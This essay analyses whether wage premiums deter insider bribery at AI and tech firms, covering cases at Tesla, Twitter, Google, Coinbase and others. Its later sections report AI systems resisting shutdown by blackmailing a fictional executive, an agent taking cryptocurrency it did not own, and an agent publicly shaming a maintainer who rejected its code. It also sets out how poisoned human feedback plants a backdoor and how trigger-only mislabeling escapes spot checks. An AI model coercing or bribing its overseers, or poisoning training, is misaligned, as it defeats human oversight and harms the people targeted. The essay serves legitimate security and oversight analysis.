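In the summer of 2020, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov travelled to Nevada to recruit a company's employee. According to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), he promised the employee $1 million to plant malicious software on the company's network so that his group could steal data and demand a ransom for it. Pressman's *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions* (2020) identified the company as Tesla. An Associated Press story in the Butler Eagle (2021) gives the offer as $500,000.

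The employee met Kriuchkov and then told Tesla, which contacted the FBI. The Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* credits this disclosure with preventing a major data theft. Kriuchkov received a ten-month sentence, most of which he had already served, and had to pay $14,825 for the time Tesla spent on the investigation.

The employee's salary is not public, but it is unlikely to explain why he refused. To deter a $1 million bribe when the chance of detection is 50 per cent, a job has to be worth $1 million more than the alternatives, and few factory jobs are. The employee may have been honest, loyal to Tesla or afraid of prison. He also had reason to doubt he would be paid, since Kriuchkov promised the money only after the software was in place. Higher pay could not have improved the outcome, which depended on the employee reporting the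 offer and the company acting on it.

This case became public because the employee reported it. We don't know how many people have received similar offers and quietly declined, or accepted.

A much smaller offer seems to have been enough at the security company CrowdStrike. In November 2025 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an employee the previous month for sharing pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. Hackers had posted some of the images online. They told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the company's network, though they are the only source for that amount. CrowdStrike said that nobody had breached its systems and that it had passed the case to the police.

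The employee's pay is not public either, but $25,000 would be a few months' salary or less for many American security professionals. A good salary should be able to deter a bribe of that size. The pay premium needed to deter it is $25,000 if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and $475,000 if the chance is 5 per cent. If the hackers' account is accurate, the employee probably either had serious money problems or badly underestimated the company's monitoring. A raise might have helped with money problems, but if the employee underestimated the monitoring, it would have been cheaper to tell staff how quickly the company catches people. Criminals have made similar offers to outsourced customer-support agents, who earn far less.

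Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In late 2014 a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later offered for sale at $42,000. After receiving the watch, he looked up private information about critics of the Saudi government, and he received at least $200,000 through a Lebanese bank account in his father's name. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

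A technology company could conceivably pay a manager enough to deter him from accepting payments of $200,000, but only if he were reasonably likely to be caught. In 2015 Twitter let some staff see users' private details that they did not need for their work, so Abouammo may have thought the risk of being caught was very small. He also received part of the money after leaving Twitter, when he no longer had a salary there to lose. Limiting access to user data would have been a more reliable protection than higher pay.

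Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, with looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia in 2015. He flew there soon after Twitter confronted him and has not stood trial, so the allegations remain untested. If they are true, higher pay would probably have done little to deter someone who could return home to a grateful government.

### A new job or a company of one's own

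Some insiders want a different career more than they want cash. Herbig describes Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who was thinking of retiring and hoped to become a well-paid consultant. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for China, told Bergersen he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners like him. Kuo also took him to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling and once put a bundle of banknotes in his shirt pocket. Bergersen gave Kuo secret information about American arms sales, believing it would go to Taiwan. A judge sentenced Bergersen to 57 months in prison.

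Bergersen already meant to leave the Pentagon, so a higher salary there would have done little to counter the promise of a partnership, though it might have made the cash and the trips less appealing. Someone posing as a future client could make the same kind of offer to an AI evaluator who hopes to start a consultancy.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. The material described the computing systems Google uses to train its AI models. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company in China, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying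 Google's technology. In late 2023, he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that a judge had acquitted him of the espionage charges because the evidence did not prove he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government, but had upheld the trade secret conviction. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The espionage counts carry up to 15 years in prison each, and the remaining trade secret counts carry up to ten. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four connected investment entities. He is appealing, according to MLex's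 *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding does not seem to have been attracted by the salary on offer in China. According to the 2024 indictment, a start-up there offered him 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock, to be its technology chief. The base salary comes to roughly $178,000 a year, less than many experienced Google engineers earn in the United States. The offer also came with a senior title and a share of the business, and he soon moved on to become chief executive of his own firm.

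Google would have found it very hard to compete with the rewards of founding a company. Suppose a founder owns 30 per cent of a new company and believes it has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $100 million. His expected share is $3 million, and he may also enjoy being in charge. Nobody has to bribe him, because he expects the stolen material to help him earn the money himself.

High pay might persuade an engineer like Ding to stay, but once he decides to leave, the threat of dismissal no longer deters him. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Companies so have good reason to check more closely what people copy in their last months, but they often learn that someone is leaving only after the copying is done.

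In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok chatbot before accepting a job at OpenAI. The company also alleged that he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock at around the same time. These are one side's claims in a civil suit.

xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported in February that Judge Rita Lin had dismissed the case but allowed xAI to revise it. She dismissed the revised version for good in June, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), because xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor has xAI's secrets, as Konduparty (2026)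 reported. The ruling dealt with OpenAI's responsibility and did not settle whether Li took anything.

The case is evidence about pay and honesty only if xAI's claims about Li are true. If they are, paying him millions did not keep him loyal. Rasmusen's satiation theory implies that someone with $7 million should care less about further gains, but it also assumes that the person sees the act as theft and fears disgrace. An engineer may instead regard the methods he helped to invent as partly his own. Stock that an employee has already sold also no longer works as a bond, because the employer can't easily take it back. A company that wants stock to protect its secrets has to keep a substantial amount unvested, or reserve the right to reclaim it after the employee leaves.

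### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

The most recent case concerns Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against him. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say footage from 5 October shows him planting a recorder.

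The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, and he is presumed innocent.

Much of the public argument has been about whether Alfozan would flee. Prosecutors told the court that the day after his arrest, his wife and baby son left the country on a one-way ticket that a Saudi military official had paid for. His lawyers replied that he had booked a family trip to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged offence, and that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to have his citizenship interview. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reported both accounts. Prosecutors also cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according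 to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The contact and the ticket could be signs of a relationship with the Saudi government, but they do not show that it asked him to record anything.

Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail on 19 October but agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to put up $500,000, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that Tse cited insufficient evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia. Alfozan's lawyers had written in their request for his release that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that nobody should assume their investigation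 was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, again citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with all the conditions and will not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

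It is too early to use this case as evidence about pay. Prosecutors referred to Alfozan's "significant compensation" from a decade in the technology industry, and his lawyers said he had about $1 million in an American investment account. If a court convicts him, he will be an example of a well-paid engineer whose salary did not prevent the offence. But nobody has publicly established a motive or shown that anyone offered him anything, so we still could not say whether a higher salary would have changed his decision.

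When Alfozan's lawyers first offered nearly all his savings as security, Tse asked whether the Saudi government would simply reimburse him if he fled and lost the money. Whatever the verdict, the question is relevant to high pay, because a briber could make the same promise about an employee's pay. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $2 million in unvested stock if the company caught them selling secrets. A foreign state could agree to replace the stock, and would pay only if the engineer was caught. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, this promise would cost the state $100,000 on average. The engineer would have to trust the state to keep its word, and would still face prison, which is much harder to insure against.

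## Case records: data labelers and other outsourced staff

Most of the insiders described so far worked directly for the organisation they betrayed, but AI companies usually outsource data labeling. Labelers earn much less than engineers, and the way AI companies buy their work leaves most of them with little to lose if a client drops them. There is no public record of anyone bribing a labeler to corrupt training data. The closest cases involve other outsourced workers, who sold customer records in India and a password in Brazil.

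### How AI companies buy labeling

An AI company typically contracts data work to an intermediary, which may pass it to a subcontractor. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* counts at least 30 intermediaries supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them. The true numbers are probably higher, because the companies rarely name their suppliers. According to Tech Policy Press, contracts can also run through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

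Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms that employ staff. Others are online platforms, such as Scale AI's Outlier, that treat workers as independent contractors and pay them a fixed sum per task. Silva notes that workers on such platforms are paid only if the client approves the result. Some of these workers also test chatbots for harmful answers after release, so they do part of an evaluator's job under a labeler's contract terms.

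Most labelers freelance or have short contracts (AFP, 2025), and the work can stop without warning. More than 1,000 Kenyan data workers lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with the labeling firm Sama, according to *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026). In 2023, American workers on a Google project at the labeling company Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The following year, Google announced that it would end the contract, citing efficiency. Nobody has shown that the raise was the reason, but workers gain little from a 45 per cent raise if their project is about to close.

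Insecure work weakens deterrence even when the hourly rate is decent. Let p be the chance that a worker who takes a bribe loses the job, and h the chance that an honest worker loses it anyway. If the worker can keep the bribe b, the Becker and Stigler condition becomes

w − v ≥ b/(p − h).

Suppose the bribe is $1,000 and half of the workers who take it lose their jobs. The pay premium needed to deter them is $2,000 if all honest workers keep their jobs, and $10,000 if 40 per cent of honest workers lose theirs too. When the whole project is about to end, taking the bribe does not change a worker's chance of losing the job, so no premium is large enough.

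Labelers often earn almost no premium over what they could earn elsewhere, because someone dropped by one platform can join another that offers similar tasks at similar rates. A physician who corrects medical answers may earn far more per hour than other labelers, but can probably earn as much in a clinic.

If a lab decides to pay labelers more, the extra money passes through intermediaries, and Thomson Reuters points out that each one takes a margin. If there are two intermediaries and each keeps 30 per cent of what it receives, the worker gets 49 cents of every extra dollar the lab pays.

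### The support agents who sold Coinbase's customer data

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, announced in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' records. Some of the agents worked for an outsourcing company, TaskUs, in the Indian city of Indore. The criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their funds. The records did not give them direct access to anyone's cryptocurrency.

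TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, according to an unnamed source quoted in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). Lawyers suing TaskUs allege that the criminals paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account and that one agent sometimes took 200 photos in a day (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). If so, one photo would have earned an agent about a third of a month's pay, and 200 photos would have earned $40,000, or roughly five to seven years' pay. TaskUs says the allegations have no merit.

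The theft affected more than 69,000 customers. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same amount as a reward for information about the criminals. It spent $311.2 million in 2025 on customer reimbursements and legal costs, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). In December its chief executive said a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

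TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore, although it says it found only two who had stolen data. If that is right, more than 200 people who had stolen nothing lost their jobs, and their successors learn that honesty will not protect them. The lawyers claim that the conspiracy included team leaders and operations managers, who should have caught the thieves, and that it had spread so far that the company could not identify everyone involved.

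Sergio Garcia, an investigator of cryptocurrency crime, told Weiss and Roberts that low wages give support agents an economic reason to accept bribes. But the agents' pay was already above India's GDP per person, and no plausible raise could have matched the alleged bribes. Doubling a $600 monthly wage for 226 people would cost about $1.6 million a year, a tiny fraction of Coinbase's loss. The raise would be worth $14,400 to an agent who expected to stay two years, the same as the alleged bribes for 72 photos. The busiest agent could allegedly earn that in less than half a day. A raise might have done more to deter colleagues whom the first thieves later asked to take a few photos.

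### The developer who sold his password

C&M Software connects Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including the instant-payment system Pix. Early on 30 June 2025, criminals used C&M's systems to drain the reserve accounts of several institutions. Three days later police arrested João Nazareno Roque, a 48-year-old junior developer at C&M. He confessed to selling his login details.

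Roque said that people who already knew where he worked approached him at a bar near his home, according to Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025). He received 5,000 reais in March for his password and another 10,000 in May for entering commands that gave the criminals remote access. The two payments came to about $2,700, according to Greig's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. On the day of the theft, the criminals told him they would discuss more money once things had calmed down, and then he lost contact with them.

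The largest known victim, BMP, lost 541 million reais (about $98 million) in 166 transfers over five hours. It says it recovered 160 million. Two other institutions told police they had lost 104 million and 49 million reais, according to an analysis published by LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. Press estimates of the total loss reached 4 billion reais.

Roque's salary is not public. The bribe was about ten times Brazil's monthly minimum wage, so it was probably useful to him but not life-changing. BMP alone lost 36,000 times that amount.

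Higher pay might have led Roque to refuse 15,000 reais, but the criminals could easily have offered more. A bribe a hundred times as large would still have been less than 0.3 per cent of what BMP lost. Requiring a second person to approve his commands, or blocking large transfers at night, would have made the theft harder whatever the size of the bribe. BMP discovered the theft only because someone at another bank called at four in the morning to ask about a transfer of 18 million reais.

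### The market for insiders

Criminals also advertise for insiders on forums and messaging channels. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a sample of 85 records collected by the security company Intel 471. Of these, 45 were attempts to recruit, 15 came from people claiming to have inside access or abilities, and 12 advertised services that depended on an insider. Recruiters wanted employees who could look up restricted information, reset accounts, reroute parcels or move a victim's phone number to a SIM card the criminals controlled. They offered a fee per action, a one-off payment or a share of the profits, and some paid finder's fees for introducing a suitable employee. Other recruiters sought people willing to apply for a job in order to abuse it.

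Flashpoint, another security company, counts such posts every month. Its *Insider Threat Report* reports 927 unique posts in October 2026, 69 of which concerned technology companies. In July Flashpoint had found 1,132, about three-quarters of them written by insiders offering their services, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*. But Flashpoint's 15 most notable posts in October were almost evenly split between insiders and recruiters, and recruiters wrote most of the posts in Intel 471's sample. So the share of posts written by insiders depends heavily on which posts an analyst counts.

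These figures are security vendors' counts of posts, so they don't measure how many crimes occurred. Flashpoint could not verify the offers, and some of the sellers are presumably scammers with no access to sell. Only 927 of the 9,731 posts were unique, so most were repeats. A recruiter who approaches someone privately, as Roque's did, may leave no post to count. Flashpoint also sells monitoring of these forums, so it benefits commercially if the market looks busy.

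The advertised prices in the table are more useful, although they too are only offers. They come from Check Point's *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech* and ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore*.

| What the criminals want | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-time access or a specific piece of information | Typically $3,000 to $15,000 | Check Point |
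| A FedEx employee who can upload tracking information | $1,000 a day | ITPro |
| Removal of a ban from a social media account | $1,000 to $7,000 | ITPro |

For a support agent earning $600 a month, $3,000 to $15,000 is five months' to two years' pay, but it covers at most three working days of what the average Anthropic employee costs. Some recruiters seem to prefer low-wage countries. ZeroFox, which also monitors these forums, found a post seeking insiders at cryptocurrency exchanges, preferably in "third-world" countries.

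A buyer of model weights would presumably offer much more than someone who wants a parcel rerouted. *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, by the security company TrendAI, predicts that AI companies will be the next high-value target for criminals recruiting insiders.

### Misconduct in labeling itself

Most known misconduct by labelers is cheating to earn more under piece rates. In 2025 *Inc.* magazine, citing internal documents, reported that Scale AI had struggled for about a year with contractors on a Google project who submitted gibberish or text copied from ChatGPT. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove such work before customers received it.

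Labelers also trade accounts. In 2025, *Business Insider* described Facebook groups where people sold or rented access to labeling platforms, including Outlier. A buyer can skip the platform's identity checks and appear to live in another country. Workers in poorer countries have good reason to want this. A survey of platform workers cited by Silva found that conditions in those countries were much worse, even for the same tasks and client. Raising pay only for American labelers would make a false American identity more valuable.

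The trade in accounts also makes dismissal much less of a threat. A banned labeler who can buy another account for $100 loses only that and a few days' work, however well the platform pays.

States can also exploit false identities. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean technology workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under stolen identities. These workers were not labelers, but a state could place a labeler in the same way, and the employer's wages would then help fund the operation.

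Labelers' use of AI is easier to measure. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to summarise texts and estimated that about 30 per cent used a language model when the instructions didn't mention one. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half, with no increase in pay.

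None of these cases involves bribery. Attackers may not need to bribe labelers, because they can put corrupted text on the public web, where developers collect training data. Someone may also have bribed labelers already without anyone noticing, because a bribed labeler's answers can look like a careless labeler's.

A briber might need only a few labelers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, 2023) shows how a malicious labeler could plant a backdoor in a model. Rando and Tramèr altered a set of human judgements so that harmful answers counted as better whenever the request contained a secret word. The backdoor survived the full training process when they corrupted about 5 per cent of the judgements. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so two of them would have supplied 5 per cent if each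 did an equal share. However, Rando and Tramèr used small models, and developers now combine human judgements with other methods, so the number of labelers needed for a current model could be quite different.

### What higher pay would change

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk between nothing and ten cents per set to put traffic-camera images in chronological order. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but no more accurately. When asked what the work was worth, people at every pay level named a little more than they were getting. Ghanaian police officers may have reacted similarly, if Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang are right that a pay rise changed what the officers thought they deserved.

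Later experiments partly qualify this result. Leib Litman and colleagues reported in 2015 that pay affected the quality of answers from Indian workers on the platform, but not from Americans. This matters for labeling, much of which is done in poorer countries. The same year, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that bonuses for good work improved quality if the bonus was large enough to notice and extra effort helped with the task.

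These experiments measured carelessness and did not test bribery. They suggest a raise alone will not make labels much more accurate. Whether it would make labelers harder to bribe depends on how long they expect to keep the job. Suppose a labeler earns $600 a month, could earn $500 elsewhere and expects the contract to last three months. The table compares a 50 per cent raise with a longer contract. It leaves out discounting and assumes the employer recovers the bribe from anyone it catches.

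| Change | What dismissal costs the labeler | Largest bribe deterred at 50% detection | Largest bribe deterred at 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $300 | $16 |
| Raise to $900 a month | $1,200 | $1,200 | $63 |
| Contract of two years | $2,400 | $2,400 | $126 |
| Both | $9,600 | $9,600 | $505 |

The longer contract deters bribes twice as large as the raise does without increasing the monthly wage, but it commits the lab to paying people when it has less work for them. Only the two together deter bribes as large as those criminals advertise, and only if the chance of detection is high.

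With direct employment, the lab would also know who its labelers were, could offer them deferred pay, and would no longer lose part of each raise to intermediaries. Labelers fired for corruption would find it harder to return by buying a new account. But the lab could no longer freely hire and drop thousands of people as projects come and go, so it might directly employ only the labelers who work on safety.

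Duplicate labeling, in which several people judge the same item, raises the chance of detection rather than the pay premium. It also protects the data directly, because the other labelers can outvote a single false answer. If a briber controls 10 per cent of a large pool of labelers and the lab assigns three at random to each item, bribed labelers will form a majority on 2.8 per cent of items. If the briber controls 30 per cent, they will form a majority on 22 per cent. Three answers cost about three times as much as one, which is affordable for simple tagging but expensive when the labelers are physicians.

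Bribed labelers are hard to catch because honest people disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73 per cent of the time, so on 100 duplicated items an honest labeler would differ from a colleague about 27 times. A labeler who had reversed 5 per cent of their answers would differ about 29 times, and chance alone often produces a gap that small. A lab can get clearer evidence by mixing in items with an obvious right answer, such as a request for help with a weapon, although a labeler bribed to mislabel only items containing a secret word would pass those.

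Voting also fails if the labelers collude. At Coinbase's supplier, the first thieves allegedly recruited colleagues at the same site, so three votes from one office may be little better than one. Large AI companies already buy from many contractors and could send copies of the same item to different ones. A briber would then have to find willing people at each.

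## When the AI system makes the offer or the threat

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI system bribing someone who oversees it. However, models have blackmailed fictional executives in tests, and an AI agent (a model that can act on its own, for example by sending emails or running programs) has publicly attacked a real person who rejected its code.

An AI system could try to influence an overseer in several ways, and pay protects against some of them much better than others.

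| What the system uses | Example | Could a wage premium counter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cryptocurrency for closing an alert | Yes, within the same limits as for a human briber |
| Favours | A confidential stock tip, or help with the overseer's own work | Partly, if the person recognises the favour as a bribe |
| Promises about the future | A fortune once the system is free of its developer | Partly, but disbelief protects more |
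| Threats | Revealing an affair or an old security breach | Hardly, and high pay can make some threats worse |
| Persuasion | Convincing a monitor that an alert is harmless | No, because the monitor believes the decision is right |
| Emotional attachment | A tester comes to feel that shutting the model down is cruel | Only by making the tester afraid to act on the feeling |

### Money and favours

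To bribe someone with money, an AI system needs funds and a way to transfer them. Some agents already have both, usually on a small scale. Since 2025 Anthropic has let a Claude model run a shop in its office, and people from a partner company restocked the shelves at the model's request. The shop lost money at first, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes it as profitable. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands, opened in February 2026. A *Wired* reporter who signed up found that much of the work was publicity for AI start-ups.

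Agents have also tried to get money that nobody gave them. During a test, an OpenAI agent searched for cryptocurrency accounts whose recovery phrases were public and took funds from one to pay a transaction fee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. In an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, an agent called Cass tried to save itself by selling mugs, as Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reported. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) had agents run simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Of these agents, those under financial pressure often chose harmful ways to recover their losses, such as dealing on the dark web.

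None of these agents bribed anyone with the money. The proceeds of an office shop would not tempt an engineer who costs Anthropic more than $1 million a year, but a few hundred dollars might tempt a data labeler who earns $600 a month. An agent that could steal cryptocurrency on a large scale would have much more to offer.

Cryptocurrency lets an AI agent pay someone without a bank account, though the recipient still has to convert it into ordinary money, usually through an exchange that checks identities and keeps records. An agent could also hide what it is by posing as a consulting client, or pay a person to approach the overseer. A wage premium would then work no better or worse than it does against a human briber.

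An AI system can offer favours more easily than money. A model with access to company files could tell someone who trades shares about an unannounced deal, or give an engineer a research result that would help them found a company. It could also be unusually helpful. An evaluator who uses a model to write code receives useful work from it all day, so extra help meant to win leniency would look like normal performance. An employer could avoid this problem by having evaluators use a different developer's model for their own work.

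### Promises the overseer has to believe

An AI system with no money could promise to pay later. People already struggle to trust each other in corrupt deals, and an AI system's promise is even less reliable. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off before the payment is due, and no court would enforce the agreement. The system may also not remember the promise, because many agents start each session with no memory except their files, which anyone with access can change. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes its agent as "ephemeral, editable", and easy to duplicate endlessly. Reputation is a weaker check on such an agent than on a person, because someone can delete the agent and start another under a new name.

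Doubt reduces the value of the offer. Suppose a model promises an evaluator $10 million and the evaluator sees a 1 per cent chance of receiving it. To someone who cares only about the average outcome, the promise is worth $100,000. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the Becker and Stigler condition requires a wage premium of $1.9 million, compared with $190 million if the evaluator fully believed the promise. Scepticism therefore reduces the required premium a hundredfold, and no realistic pay rise could have as large an effect.

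The model could make its offer more credible by paying part of the money in advance. But the evaluator could keep the money and report the dangerous behaviour anyway, like the official in Abbink's laboratory game. The model could then threaten to reveal the first payment.

Promises about a distant future are harder to counter with pay. A model might tell an overseer that AI systems will soon control most of the world's wealth and will reward those who helped them. If the overseer believes this, their current salary may seem worth little, because the job would disappear in that future anyway. Most people would presumably dismiss such an offer, but some AI staff expect systems to become that powerful and may find it less absurd.

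### Blackmail in a simulated office

The best-known evidence on threats comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model read messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The model could send emails without approval, and the researchers counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair.

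Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) gives 79 to 96 per cent as the range for all 16 models, but some of the other models blackmailed him much less often. Instructing the models not to endanger people reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

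The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of preventing the shutdown, and they placed the compromising information where the model was certain to read it, so these percentages are not the chance that a model would blackmail someone in a real office. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

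The executive was also fictional, so the study measured how often models make threats and not how often people give in to them.

Small changes to the situation made a large difference to how often models used coercion. Hryszko describes a 2025 study by Gomez in which the blackmail rate across ten models fell from 38.7 to 1.2 per cent when they could report their concerns to an outside body. However, two of the models used sensitive information coercively even when nothing threatened them or their goals. In 3,000 trials of his own with four models, Hryszko changed only how the instructions described the relationship between the model and the people it worked with. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of coercive responses fell from 41.5 to 19 per cent. The other models produced too few coercive responses for a useful comparison.

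According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic thinks earlier models did so mainly because their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which did not prepare them to act as agents. Training a model on examples of refusing similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, misconduct fell to 3 per cent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas.

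A perfect score on a well-known test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing people after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot rule out catastrophic actions by its models. Lynch and colleagues searched for and found other kinds of misconduct in simulations of newer models from six developers, including cases in which an AI agent coached people to disclose confidential information.

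### An attack on a real gatekeeper

The closest real case involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character, apparently to shame him into accepting the code.

The agent's anonymous operator later said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. On his website, The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote the post while pretending to be an AI agent. He favours the first explanation partly because the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. The operator had not told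 it to be malicious, but its written personality included the instruction "Don't stand down". Another agent wrote angry blog posts about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

Like an evaluator, Shambaugh decided whether an AI system's work was good enough to use. He was unpaid, so he had no wage premium to protect, but he did not give in. He says he was prepared to resist because he understood such agents, had already removed personal information from the internet, and had time to publish his own account the same day.

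### Silver or lead

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models what happens when a briber can also make threats. The title means "silver or lead", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. The model also covers smear campaigns and malicious lawsuits, which are closer to what an AI system could do today.

An official earns a wage w. A pressure group offers a bribe b for a favour and threatens harm worth t if the official refuses. Doing the favour costs the official c, which can include a guilty conscience, the effort of keeping the deal secret and the risk of detection. The official accepts if

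w + b − c ≥ w − t.

The wage is on both sides and cancels out, leaving

b ≥ c − t.

Without a threat, the group must pay $200,000 for a favour that costs the official $200,000. A threat of harm worth $150,000 lowers the price to $50,000, whether the official earns $60,000 a year or $600,000. The group also saves money because it pays the bribe only if the official accepts, and it carries out the threat only if the official refuses. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that threats make bribes smaller and corruption more common, since groups can afford to pursue favours that were not worth the full bribe.

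Salary matters again if an official who accepts might be caught and dismissed. Under the Becker and Stigler condition, an honest evaluator kept the full wage w. With a threat, the evaluator who refuses ends up with w − t, and honesty requires

w − v ≥ (b(1 − p) + t)/p,

where v is the outside option and p the detection probability. The table shows the wage premium needed to deter a $50,000 bribe combined with a threat.

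| Threatened harm | Premium needed at 5% detection | Premium needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
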